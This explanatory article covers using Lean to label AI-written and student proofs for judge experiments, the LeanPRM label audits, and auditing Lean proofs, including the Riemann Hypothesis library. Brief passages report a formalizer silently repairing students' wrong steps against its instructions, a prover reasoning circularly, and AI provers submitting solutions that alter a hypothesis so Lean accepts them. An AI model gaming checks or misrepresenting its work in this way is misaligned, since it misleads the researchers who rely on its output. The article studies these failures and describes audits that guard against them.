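| Lean accepts a proof of the negation | The theorem is false | The prose is flawed, and so is every other argument for the theorem |

The Erdős problem shows how an accepted proof can leave the prose untested. Reservoir, an online index of Lean packages, lists another formal disproof of the conjecture, based on a one-page argument by Levent Alpöge. It uses more elementary mathematics and reaches a weaker conclusion, without the fixed δ. That conclusion is still enough to disprove the conjecture, but the formal proof doesn't show whether OpenAI's argument contains a mistake.

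Attempts to formalize a proof often fail even when the prose is fine. Of the 56 student proofs that experts considered fully correct, LeanSide marked 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete. Its prover relied on a small library of lemmas that the researchers had built around the expected solutions, so it sometimes failed on an unusual but valid approach. In other cases, the student had left out something a human would take for granted. For example, if a student wrote P = UΣV without saying that the letters stood for matrices, LeanSide might treat them as ordinary numbers.

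A stronger prover would fail less often, but its failures still wouldn't show that a proof was flawed. In the tests by Klingner and colleagues, the best model failed on 8% of the competition problems after 32 rounds. Labelling every failure "flawed" would also bias the labels, since sound proofs that use unfamiliar methods would be the most likely to be mislabelled. It is safer to leave any proof the prover fails on unlabelled until an expert has read it.

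A proof of the negation is much more informative. Any proof of Erdős's conjecture written before 2026 must contain a mistake, so a researcher could label it "flawed" without reading it. Buzzard had a similar experience with a smaller claim. He had asked two AI models to write an exposition of a topic in algebra that he wanted in Lean, and a Logos tool he was trying out for the job produced an explicit counterexample to one of the claims. He writes in his Xena Project post that he had missed the error when he read the text, and that a disproof is much more powerful than a report that an AI system couldn't follow the argument.

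Disproofs can't identify the flawed proof in a matched pair, though, because the theorem is true. Lean will never accept the theorem's negation unless the axioms are inconsistent, so evidence of the flaw has to come from the steps of the proof.

### A bad proof of a true theorem

Here is another proof that 12 divides n if 4 and 6 do. When two numbers divide n, so does their product. So 4 × 6 = 24 divides n, and since 12 divides 24, 12 divides n.

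The conclusion is true, but the proof is flawed. Both 4 and 6 divide 12, but their product, 24, does not. The rule about products holds when the two numbers have no common factor greater than 1, but 4 and 6 share the factor 2. A judge who rejects the proof for this reason is right.

A formalizer could handle this proof in several ways:

```lean
-- ignores the prose: Lean accepts
theorem direct (n : Nat) (h4 : 4 ∣ n) (h6 : 6 ∣ n) : 12 ∣ n := by
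  omega

-- repairs the prose: Lean accepts
theorem repaired (n : Nat) (h4 : 4 ∣ n) (h6 : 6 ∣ n) : 12 ∣ n := by
  have step1 : 12 ∣ n := by omega   -- the prose has 24 here
  exact step1

-- keeps the mistake: Lean rejects
theorem literal (n : Nat) (h4 : 4 ∣ n) (h6 : 6 ∣ n) : 12 ∣ n := by
  have step1 : 24 ∣ n := by omega
  omega
```

The `direct` version contains nothing from the prose, so anyone comparing the two would notice the difference. The repair is harder to spot because it only replaces "product" with "least common multiple", which is 12 for 4 and 6, and this makes the reasoning valid. For a model that has to fix Lean's error, this is an easy change to make, since it is small and it works. The model may even treat 24 as a typo.

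Only the `literal` version exposes the flaw, by failing. The failure alone would not prove that the step is wrong, but the counterexample n = 12 does, and someone could also write a Lean proof of that counterexample.

### Silent repair in students' proofs

Guo and colleagues measured how often a formalizer changes what a writer meant. They made LeanSide available to an advanced undergraduate course in linear algebra, with 14 questions released over 13 weeks. They then analysed individual two-hour sessions with 23 students, none of whom could write even a simple proof in Lean. The students wrote proofs, read the feedback and revised. LeanSide displayed a back-translation of each step's Lean version next to the step, with a green mark if Lean had verified it.

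Two researchers who knew the course, with the instructor settling disagreements, judged whether each step was correct and whether the Lean version made the same claim:

| Students' steps | Number | Lean version made a different claim |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,038 | 18 (2%) |
| Wrong | 117 | 22 (19%) |

The formalizer changed only 40 of the 1,155 steps, or 3%, but it was about ten times as likely to change a wrong step as a correct one. The overall rate doesn't show this difference, which matters because the wrong steps are the most important ones in an experiment on judges.

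In 12 cases, the system corrected a small mistake, although it had been instructed to preserve the student's meaning even when the student was wrong. For example, a student might forget to transpose a matrix and so multiply two matrices whose sizes don't fit. In Lean, a matrix's size is part of its type, so this step won't compile even as a statement. The model kept revising it until it compiled, which meant restoring the transpose. Many of the other changes came from vague steps, which the system turned into stronger claims than the student seemed to intend.

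The 12 corrections affected about 10% of the wrong steps. Suppose a formalizer silently repaired 10 of 100 flawed proofs, and Lean accepted these along with all 100 sound ones. Then 10 of the 110 proofs labeled "sound", or 9%, would be flawed. The rate could be higher or lower for AI-written proofs, which may contain fewer such slips and more missing arguments. LeanSide also used fast, relatively weak models. The researchers expect stronger ones to be slightly more faithful, but a stronger prover could repair much larger gaps.

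Back-translations, written by a model that saw only the Lean code and error messages, helped the students catch these changes. The students agreed with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful steps, and in 11 revisions they discovered their own mistake because the verified claim differed from what they had written. But they missed three unfaithful claims, usually because they looked elsewhere after seeing the green mark. A researcher should therefore compare every step with the prose, including the steps Lean accepted.

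Even when the claims match perfectly, the reasons behind them may differ, and comparing the claims alone won't reveal this. One student learned from comments in the Lean code that a verified equation held only because both sides were zero, not for the reason the student had in mind. Another found that the prover had justified a step by using the theorem's final conclusion, which made the argument circular.

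### Does a Lean proof follow Euclid?

Mao and colleagues studied this difference using the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*. They formalized 92 propositions and tried to make each Lean proof follow the textbook argument.

Proposition 6 of Book I states that if two angles of a triangle are equal, the sides opposite them are equal. Euclid assumes that one side, AB, is longer than the other, AC. He marks a point D on AB so that DB has the same length as AC, and shows that triangle DBC would then equal triangle ACB, of which it is only a part. This is absurd, so the sides must be equal.

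The researchers give three proofs that Lean accepts. One flips the triangle over and places it on itself, which is valid but uses none of Euclid's steps. Another, from the earlier project LeanEuclid, has the same general shape as Euclid's argument but leaves many of his sentences to a single automatic tactic. The third, by Pistis, has a separate claim for each of Euclid's sentences.

To make "following the text" more precise, Mao and colleagues set five conditions:

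- The pieces of text, put together in order, make up the whole prose proof.
- Each piece makes one assertion.
- The Lean versions of its assertion and assumptions say the same thing as the prose.
- The assertions appear in the same order in Lean as in the prose.
- Any proposition that the prose cites appears in the Lean proof before the step that cites it.

Programs can check the order and the citations, but human experts have to check whether each piece means the same thing in Lean as in the prose. The researchers say these conditions are necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and they consider complete faithfulness impossible because a formal proof must fill in what the prose leaves out.

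Fourteen researchers and students who knew Lean and geometry compared the Pistis proofs with LeanEuclid's, without knowing which was which. They wrote 127 reviews, covering a random 30 of the 48 propositions in Book I. Their average rating for how closely the steps followed the text was 4.52 for Pistis and 3.68 for LeanEuclid, and in 73% of comparisons they judged that the Pistis proof represented the textbook better. This is good evidence that a pipeline can stay closer to the prose if its designers require it to. The reviews don't measure how often Pistis would repair a flawed proof, because the reviewers were comparing two formalizations of Euclid and not looking for repaired mistakes.

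Keeping a formalization close to the text also takes work. Once the claims were in place, Claude Opus 4.8, given 12 hours for each attempt, completed only 6 of 15 propositions without Pistis's search method and tools. With them it completed all 15, at an average cost of about $16 per proof. Those figures don't include the experts' time, and research proofs would be harder to split into single assertions than Euclid's short sentences.

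Pistis also found at least 52 gaps in the text. Of these, 33 were assumptions that the system could not establish automatically, 17 were other missing steps and 2 were wrong citations in the English translation. One cites the proposition about halving an angle instead of the one about halving a line, but few mathematicians would reject a proof for that. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which omissions count as gaps is subjective, so an experimenter needs to set a rule for this before labelling begins. One option is to let the formalizer add small claims between steps but not change the steps themselves, and have an expert decide whether a competent reader could have supplied each addition.

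The system can also expose more serious mistakes. An AI-written proof of Proposition 5, which states that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, included an intermediate claim that a certain angle was a right angle. Pistis produced a Lean proof that this claim was false. The proposition is true, so a formalizer that didn't have to follow the written proof could have proved it another way and missed the mistake.

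## Labelling single steps and finding proofs that are certainly flawed

A judge who rejects a proof should be able to say which step is wrong, and researchers need a label for every step to score that answer. People can write these labels, but this is expensive. PRM800K, a collection of AI-written solutions to short mathematics problems, needed about 800,000 labels. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used Lean to label the steps of prose proofs without human annotators. Its labels for sound proofs seem reliable, but many of its labels for flawed proofs may be wrong.

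### How LeanPRM labels a proof

LeanSide and Pistis translate a finished proof into Lean, whereas LeanPRM has one model write the prose and the Lean version together. LeanPRM started from about 17,800 theorems that other projects had stated in Lean, mostly competition-style problems in algebra, inequalities and number theory. For each theorem, a model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, wrote one proof in numbered steps, each a sentence of prose with a matching piece of Lean code.

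The researchers wanted to collect the model's mistakes, so they never showed it how Lean responded to its code. If they had, it would have repaired its mistakes or given up. They always asked it for a real proof and never for an error.

Lean then checks the code. If a piece fails, the researchers label the earlier steps correct, and the failing step and everything after it incorrect. If the whole proof compiles and a second model agrees that the prose matches the code, they label every step correct.

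A piece of code can fail even when the sentence next to it is sound. One attempted proof that 2ᵈ − 1 divides 2ⁿ − 1 whenever d divides n relied on the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ. The code failed because it cited the library theorem for this fact in a form that the installed version of Mathlib did not accept. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) points out that a true step can also be useless where it appears in a Lean proof, for instance because it mentions an object that the proof hasn't introduced.

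The second model therefore reads Lean's error message and classifies the failure. It may fix a syntax error once, without changing the mathematics. It sorts the remaining failures into six mathematical classes, such as a missing case or an unjustified assumption, and four formal ones, such as an automatic tactic that can't prove the goal. The researchers kept a failed proof only if its first failure was mathematical, which removed about 36% of the failed attempts. The final collection has 10,634 proofs with 152,005 step labels. Every step is labelled "correct" in 6,370 of the proofs, and the other 4,264 contain an error.

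Writing the prose and Lean versions together leaves less room for silent repair, because nobody translates the prose afterwards. But it also makes the prose read like a commentary on code. The opening of one proof includes the phrase "reason classically", which describes a Lean command and would puzzle most students.

An experimenter would also have to remove clues that give away which proofs are flawed. The researchers deleted flawed proofs in which the failing step contained a word that gave away the error, such as "unjustified", but the faulty sentence in one of their published examples still contains the phrase "the weak point of this attempted construction". The source of a theorem is also a clue, because most of the flawed proofs come from NuminaMath and most of the sound ones from Lean-Workbook. A judge who rejected every NuminaMath proof and accepted every Lean-Workbook proof would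 be right about 84% of the time without reading any. The researchers corrected for this imbalance in training, and an experiment with judges should have equal numbers of sound and flawed proofs from each source.

Several earlier projects used formal tools to check reasoning step by step. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced FoVer, which uses the programs Z3 and Isabelle, rather than Lean, to label the steps of formal solutions. It found that training on these labels also helped models find errors in prose. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) translated the steps of finished prose solutions into Lean to help choose the best of several solutions. *LeanTutor* (2025) describes a tutor that checks students' prose proofs in Lean without showing them the code.

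### Training a verifier on the labels

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used their collection to train verifiers, models that read a prose proof and mark each step correct or incorrect. The verifier never sees any Lean. For a flawed proof, its reward in training is:

```
reward = 0.7 × (share of correct steps accepted) × (share of incorrect steps rejected)
       + 0.3 if the overall verdict is right
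```

For a sound proof, the verifier gets the full reward if it accepts every step and nothing otherwise.

The researchers illustrate the formula with a six-step proof about a group, a set with an operation similar to multiplication. Step 5 claims without justification that two elements, x and y, satisfy yxy⁻¹ = x. Steps 1 to 4 are therefore correct, and steps 5 and 6 are incorrect. Suppose the verifier notices the problem one step late and rejects only step 6. It has accepted all four correct steps and rejected one of the two incorrect ones, and its overall verdict is right, so it earns 0.7 × 1 × ½ + 0.3 = 0.65. Other answers would earn:

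| Steps rejected | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps rejected | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0.825 |
| Only 6 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 0.65 |
| All six | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0.30 |
| None | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0 |

Multiplying the two shares keeps a verifier from earning the step part of the reward by giving every step the same label. In this proof, objecting one step too early also lowers the reward less than objecting one step too late.

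The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the Lean labels, and trained a second copy for equally long on the human labels of PRM800K. They then tested both on 200 proofs that they had held back, half of them flawed, and on four existing benchmarks. On their own test set, LeanPRM-Bench, a model gets credit for a proof only if it labels every step correctly. The other benchmarks use different measures, so the scores are comparable only within a row:

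| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on human labels | Trained on Lean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

The human labels did better only on ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble those in PRM800K. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution, whereas LeanPRM labels any unjustified step incorrect. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think this difference explains most of the human labels' advantage, but they haven't tested this. An experimenter would have to tell judges which rule applies, or careful judges could lose points for following the other one.

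The experiment also can't separate the effect of Lean's labels from the effect of the proofs, because the human labels are for a different kind of text. Nobody has trained a verifier on the same proofs with labels from another source. Practice at solving problems is not a substitute for labels, though. The researchers trained a third copy of the model to find final answers, and it scored 48.3 on LeanPRM-Bench, practically the same as before training.

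Four commercial models with no special training for the task scored 71.7 (Claude Sonnet 5), 75.3 (GPT-5.6 Sol), 78.3 (Claude Fable 5.1) and 80.3 (Claude Opus 5) on LeanPRM-Bench. The small verifier scored in the same range as these much larger models, but it had learned from proofs and labels made in the same way as the test. On Hard2Verify, which has no connection to LeanPRM, the commercial models scored 81 to 86 and the verifier scored 72.8.

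### How far to trust the labels

The commercial models' scores depend on the labels being right. To check them, the researchers asked Claude Opus 5 to read 100 proofs from the collection as it was before they removed the formal failures, and to name the first incorrect step, if there was one. Opus 5 did not see the labels. It gave a usable answer for 99 proofs:

| Label based on Lean | Proofs | Auditor disagreed |
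|---|---|---|
| Every step correct | 52 | 1 (2%) |
| Contains an error | 47 | 20 (43%) |

The labels are so unequal because passing is much harder than failing. A proof passes only if all its code works and the second model finds that the prose matches. A single bad piece of code is enough for it to fail, whatever the mathematics is like. (Passing isn't a perfect guarantee either. A text search found `sorry` in one of the training proofs labelled correct.)

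In a second audit, the researchers examined 30 failing steps from each of six error classes. In the four formal classes, Opus 5 judged 77–93% of the steps sound, so the researchers excluded these classes from the final collection. They had to replace 30 of the 100 flawed proofs in LeanPRM-Bench for the same reason.

However, the filter did not solve the problem. In each of the two largest mathematical classes (unjustified assumptions and invalid inequality bounds), Opus 5 judged 13 of the 30 steps sound, and both classes are still in the collection. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think most of the steps judged sound are correct, and that the second model mistook a formal failure for a mathematical one.

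The auditor, Opus 5, is a model, so 13 out of 30 is a rate of disagreement, not a measured error rate. It comes from the same family as the models that wrote the proofs and may find a bad step convincing for the same reason they did, in which case some of the disputed labels are right. But its instructions for the second audit said that a proof checker had flagged the step as incorrect, which should have made it more inclined to find fault. With only 30 steps in a class, chance alone leaves a wide range for the disagreement rate, from about 27% to 61%.

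In *Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation*, Leang, Hong and colleagues (2025) used Lean's verdicts on whole solutions to choose training data. In a manual check of 54 verdicts, 5 of the 37 solutions that passed were wrong and 3 of the 17 that failed were right. A model translated the finished solutions into Lean, so silent repair of errors during translation may explain why more wrong solutions passed than in LeanPRM.

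### A disputed step

All four commercial models mislabelled the same 26 proofs in LeanPRM-Bench. These could be the hardest proofs, or some of their labels could be wrong. The researchers print part of one of these proofs, and it suggests that both explanations can be true.

The theorem states that among any 1985 different natural numbers whose prime factors are all below 26, some four have a product that is a fourth power. There are nine primes below 26, so the numbers fall into at most 2⁹ = 512 groups, according to which of these primes divide them an odd number of times. The product of two numbers from the same group is always a square. Step 5 of the proof removes such pairs one after another until at most 512 numbers are left, and concludes that a set of n numbers contains at least (n − 512)/2 separate pairs. The code for this step failed, and LeanPRM labels the step an unjustified assumption.

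As ordinary mathematics, though, step 5 looks sound. As long as more than 512 numbers are left, two of them must belong to the same group, so there is always another pair to remove. The gap seems to be in step 6, which takes the square root of each pair's product and counts the roots as if every pair had a different one. Two pairs can share a root, since 1 × 36 and 4 × 9 both equal 6².

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first objected at step 6, which the benchmark counts as wrong. Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 accepted the whole proof. The proof is therefore probably flawed, as labelled, but the label probably marks the wrong step. A score based on the step labels gives the two good judges no more credit than the two that accepted the proof.

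Another of the 26 proofs shows a problem with the labelling rule. It has 19 steps and breaks off after the last one, which only introduces the letter S for a sum. LeanPRM labels that step incorrect because the argument stops there, but a definition like this can't be false. A judge who said the proof was unfinished would be right. Unfinished proofs should have their own label.

### What wrong labels do to a judge's score

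The two classes with 13 disputed steps out of 30 make up about half of the remaining flawed proofs. Even if every label in the other four mathematical classes were right, about 22% of the flawed proofs would have a wrong step label. If those four classes are as unreliable as the first two, the figure is 43%.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the disputed proofs contain no other error and are really sound. The judge from the earlier example accepts 90% of sound proofs and 20% of flawed ones. With 43% of the "flawed" labels wrong, the formula for label errors gives:

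```
measured false acceptance rate = 0.57 × 0.20 + 0.43 × 0.90 ≈ 50%
```

If 22% are wrong, the result is 35%. A perfect judge would appear to accept between 22% and 43% of the flawed proofs. The measured acceptance of sound proofs would hardly change, because only about 2% of those labels are in dispute. An experimenter could easily conclude that judges recognize sound proofs well but catch errors poorly, even though the difference comes from the labels.

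These errors also limit scores on LeanPRM-Bench. If 22 to 43 of its 100 flawed proofs have a wrong step label, a perfect judge would score only about 78 to 89. The commercial models scored 72 to 80, which may be closer to the best possible result than it seems.

The labels can still be useful for training a verifier, because it learns from thousands of proofs and the errors partly cancel out. Labels used to score judges need to be more accurate. Experts should spend most of their time on the proofs that Lean rejected, since the wrong labels are likely to be among them.

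### Where to get flawed proofs

LeanPRM's flawed proofs are genuine failed attempts. A researcher can also insert errors into sound proofs, or ask a model to argue for a statement that Lean has already shown to be false:

| Source | How natural the error is | Is the proof certainly flawed? | Is the place known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine failed attempts | Natural, and often subtle | No, Lean may have rejected sound mathematics | Usually, but Lean may point to the wrong step |
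| Errors inserted on purpose | Often artificial | Only if somebody shows that the changed step is false or unjustified | Yes |
| Arguments for a disproved statement | Natural, but the task is unusual | Yes, if the formal statement matches the prose | No |

Genuine attempts are the best source of subtle errors, because errors a model makes while trying to be right resemble those a judge would have to find in practice. In one LeanPRM proof of an inequality, step 8 states a long algebraic identity with a wrong coefficient in one term. All four commercial models caught the mistake, but another version of the small verifier, trained for longer and partly on other data, accepted the whole proof. The genuine errors in LeanPRM all come from Claude models, however, and other systems may make different ones.

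Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, tried five ways of producing flawed proofs for competition problems. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote or altered the proofs, and a model then had to choose between a correct proof and an incorrect one. It got credit only if it chose correctly in both orders, so guessing would score about 25%. The table shows the scores of Opus 4.5 and of CompassJudger-14B, a smaller model trained to compare answers:

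| How the flawed proof arises | Opus 4.5 | CompassJudger-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Change one small detail of a correct proof | 46% | 28% |
| Add comments that defend a prover's failed proof | 52% | 34% |
| Write Python code instead of a Lean proof | 72% | 100% |
| Make a mistake typical of AI provers, such as citing the wrong theorem | 50% | 12% |
| Write a long, elaborate proof that fails | 60% | 2% |

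Python code is easy to spot because a judge only has to recognize the language. The long proofs almost always fooled CompassJudger, which suggests that it was rewarding effort. Opus 4.5 did worst on the small changes, but with 50 pairs in each row, the differences between 46% and 60% could be due to chance. Being able to write proofs did not help much. Gödel-Prover-V2-32B, the best of the specialized provers, scored only 8% on the small changes.

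Apart from the Python answers, these flawed proofs are written in Lean, so an experimenter can't simply show them to people who read prose. Translating them can also make the error disappear. Ulusan and colleagues give an example like this one, in which somebody swaps two assumptions:

```lean
theorem chain (a b c : Nat) (h1 : a < b) (h2 : b < c) : a < c :=
  Nat.lt_trans h1 h2      -- Lean accepts

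theorem swapped (a b c : Nat) (h1 : a < b) (h2 : b < c) : a < c :=
  Nat.lt_trans h2 h1      -- Lean rejects
```

The rule `Nat.lt_trans` needs its two inequalities in the right order. Lean rejects the step if they are swapped, even though the same step in prose, "since b < c and a < b, we have a < c", is sound.

It would be safer to insert the error into the prose and then prove in Lean that the changed step is false. In the earlier example about divisibility, changing 12 to 24 in one step produces the claim that if 4 and 6 divide n, then 24 divides n. A short proof shows that this is wrong:

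```lean
theorem changed_step_false : ¬ ∀ n : Nat, 4 ∣ n → 6 ∣ n → 24 ∣ n := by
  intro h
  exact absurd (h 12 (by decide) (by decide)) (by decide)
```

The proof assumes the claim, applies it to 12, and uses `decide` to check that 4 and 6 divide 12 but 24 does not. The changed proof is certainly flawed, and the researcher knows where. The original and changed proofs also form a matched pair for the same true theorem. But inserted mistakes tend to be artificial, as Kamoi and colleagues warn, and a judge may notice that one line doesn't fit the rest.

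Arguments for a disproved statement avoid that problem because the model writes the whole argument. As with proofs of Erdős's conjecture, a researcher can label them "flawed" without reading them, provided the formal statement means the same as the prose version.

To keep judges from just looking for a counterexample, the researcher can choose a statement that fails only in unusual cases. For example, the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime holds for every n from 0 to 39 but fails at n = 40, where the value is 41². A judge who tried a few small numbers would find nothing wrong. A capable model might also reply that the statement is false instead of trying to prove it, and the proofs it does write may be more strained than its usual flawed ones.

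Lean can help locate the flaw in such an argument. Suppose a formalizer turns each step into a separate lemma, as LeanSide does, and Lean accepts that the lemmas together imply the theorem. Since the theorem is false, at least one lemma must be false, and a prover can try to disprove them one at a time. If Lean doesn't accept that the lemmas imply the theorem, the flaw may be in how the steps fit together, and an expert has to check.

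The same technique would improve the labels on genuine failed attempts. After Lean rejects a step, a prover could search for a case that satisfies the theorem's assumptions and all the earlier steps but makes the rejected step false. If Lean confirms such a case, the proof certainly contains a natural error at a known step, so these proofs should form the core of the flawed set. The set also needs other proofs, because the search would miss true claims that the argument fails to justify, and unjustified assumptions are the largest error class in LeanPRM. For those, the researcher still needs experts to decide whether the prose gives a good enough reason.

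## Auditing a proof that Lean has accepted

Most Lean users run it on a file, see no errors and move on. That works for mathematicians who want to find their own mistakes. An AI prover, however, may have learned to produce whatever Lean accepts, and often nobody has read the code it writes. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Rute (2025) complained that Lean had no clear notion of "correctness" for such cases. He wrote that abuse had been rare, but he wanted the tools to be ready before anyone needed them.

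A researcher who uses Lean to label proofs needs the same tools, because a false acceptance can produce a wrong label.

### The audit, step by step

The auditor first compiles the files in a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps a program away from the rest of the computer. Tactics are programs, so compiling a stranger's proof runs the stranger's code. Building everything from source also rules out a proof that works only because of some file on the author's machine. Rute notes that proofs by amateurs and AI systems often don't compile.

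The next step is to search the file's text for `sorry`, which marks an unfinished part, `axiom`, which introduces a new assumption, and the tactic `native_decide`. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, points out that this tactic leaves part of the checking to Lean's compiler, so a reader has to trust much more code than the kernel. A text search takes seconds and shows where the gaps are, but it can miss a gap that a tactic creates while the file compiles.

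The third step, listing the axioms with `#print axioms`, catches such gaps. Rute doesn't rule out axioms beyond the three standard ones, since a proof may need an earlier result that is too hard to formalize, but he thinks each extra axiom makes the proof twice as hard to trust.

A proof can pass all of these checks and still prove the wrong theorem. The fourth step is therefore to compare the statement that the prover proved with the one that the researcher set. Lean FRO's tool for this is called Comparator. It takes two files, a challenge and a solution. Here is a challenge based on the earlier example about divisibility, with a solution that should fail:

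```lean
-- Challenge.lean, which the researcher writes and reviews
theorem twelve_dvd (n : Nat) (h4 : 4 ∣ n) (h6 : 6 ∣ n) : 12 ∣ n := by
  sorry

-- Solution.lean, which the AI system submits
theorem twelve_dvd (n : Nat) (h4 : 4 ∣ n) (h6 : 24 ∣ n) : 12 ∣ n := by
  omega
```

The solution compiles, contains no `sorry` and needs no unusual axioms. But it assumes that 24 divides n, where the challenge assumes only that 6 does, so Comparator rejects it. A person might overlook the changed number, especially in a file of several thousand lines. Comparing only the text of the two theorems could also miss a change, because a solution could keep the wording but alter a definition that the theorem uses.

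The researcher sets up the comparison in a short configuration file, whose format the tool's page on Reservoir gives:

```json
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["twelve_dvd"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

Comparator follows the model of an earlier tool, SafeVerify. In a discussion of the two on the forum (Böving and Rute, 2025), Rute explains that with this design, if the tool accepts the solution, a person only has to read the smaller file to check whether its definitions and statements are right. Someone trustworthy still has to write that file.

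The fifth step is to export the proof as inert data, meaning text that a program can read without running any of the author's code. Lean normally stores a compiled proof in a binary file, and a tool called lean4checker can rerun the kernel on that file. According to the Lean manual, this catches theorems that got into the file without passing through the kernel, but it doesn't check whether the file is well formed. Another tool, lean4export, writes out the definitions, statements and finished proof terms as text, without the tactics that built the terms. When another forum member presented a site for comparing kernels, Rute (2026) asked which form of input the kernels took, because some forms are easier to abuse than others.

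Finally, the researcher checks the export with at least one independently written kernel. The last line of the configuration file turns on one such kernel, nanoda, in addition to Lean's own. Comparator can do most of the audit in one run, including the sandbox, the export and the axiom check. It was still a test version when Rute wrote his post in December 2025. By August 2026 Anthropic was calling it "the standard validation tool".

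### Independent kernels and verified kernels

Lean's kernel is a small proof checker, but such checkers have had bugs that let a false statement through, including one in the summer of 2026, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*. There are two ways to reduce this risk.

One way to guard against a bug in Lean's kernel is to also check the proof with a second kernel, written from scratch to follow the rules of Lean's logic and preferably in a different language. nanoda, for example, is written in Rust. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another.

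But both programs apply the same rules. If someone could derive a contradiction from those rules, every correctly written kernel would accept the derivation, so running more kernels would not reveal the problem. Two programmers can also misread the same rule in the same way.

The other way is to prove that a kernel is correct. Two checkers for Lean, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. This covers both mistakes in the program and flaws in Lean's logic, because the proof connects what the checker accepts with what is true in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. The guarantee therefore assumes that set theory, which most mathematicians accept, is consistent. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, since Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

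A verified kernel's guarantee depends on somebody checking the correctness proof, presumably with another proof assistant, and on the computer running the program as written. The guarantee covers only the proofs the kernel accepts. It may still reject a valid proof, for instance because it runs out of memory.

### The Riemann Hypothesis as a test

In the forum discussion that Rute started, Elliot Glazer imagined a website that would take anybody's Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and either congratulate them or show them the first error. Less than a year later, Lean's users had to do such a check.

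On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge published a four-page note, in which he said that he believed he had found a proof while working with Claude. With it came a Lean library in 14 compressed archives. HeadTopics gives its size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. There was no paper. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Alpöge said the argument was still extraordinarily long, so he released the Lean code first and promised an explanation later. (The figure of 250,000 pages for a prose version needs caution. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1* (2026) reports that Alpöge apologized for a joke about it.)

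Specialists would normally question the author about any step they doubted. This author couldn't fully vouch for the argument himself, so the case for the proof rested almost entirely on the audit. Mint (2026) reports that he was releasing the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". He wrote that Claude had far outpaced him near the end, and that he only partly knew higher-rank automorphic forms, an advanced part of number theory.

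Kevin Buzzard had published a list of criteria eight days earlier. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* summarizes them as four questions for any proof that someone claims to have checked in Lean. Is the formal statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

Other people had written Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, so Alpöge couldn't have chosen a convenient wording. Lean's users put that statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and compared it with his theorem. Andrew Sutherland ran many of the checks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and published a log. The main results, as HeadTopics, Xataka and unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) report them, were:

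| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compiling | All 175,187 files compiled without errors |
| Axioms | The five main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms |
| Statement | Comparator and con-leche both matched the theorem to Mathlib's Riemann Hypothesis |
| nanoda | Accepted the full export in 27 minutes 42 seconds, on 80 threads |
| con-leche | Accepted the full export in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
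| lean4lean, another separate checker | Accepted all 175,187 files |

Five of the files failed in lean4lean at first because they reached a limit on the number of computing steps. They passed when Sutherland raised the limit.

Dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same export file, and an isolated rebuild at MIT matched it byte for byte. A kernel checks only the file it is given, so if the exports had differed, the checkers might have been run on different proofs.

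### What the two communities certified

On 21 November, the day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement, which Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints it in full. The communities declared "full confidence" in the proof and said that it met all four of Buzzard's criteria and that they had run the checks on an inert export, so that any malicious code in the 17 million lines could not interfere.

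The joint statement includes Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had examined the export. But according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, Sutherland's log of 22 November still listed the official kernel's recheck of the full export as running. Somebody else may have finished the same run first, or the communities may have counted a recheck of the individual files, which unwire.hk reports as complete. The discrepancy matters little in practice, since nanoda and con-leche had both accepted the full export by then.

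The certification covers the classical Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the zeta function. Alpöge also claims the generalized hypothesis, which extends it to a larger family of functions. The library contains a version for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that mathematicians use to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. The five theorems Sutherland compared include some of this kind, and these cover every Dirichlet L-function but not the wider classes of L-functions for which mathematicians also expect the hypothesis to hold.

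The kernels therefore provide strong evidence for the generalized theorem, but the joint statement doesn't certify it. The difference is who has vouched for the formal statement. In December, IBTimes Australia still described the certification as covering only the classical hypothesis.

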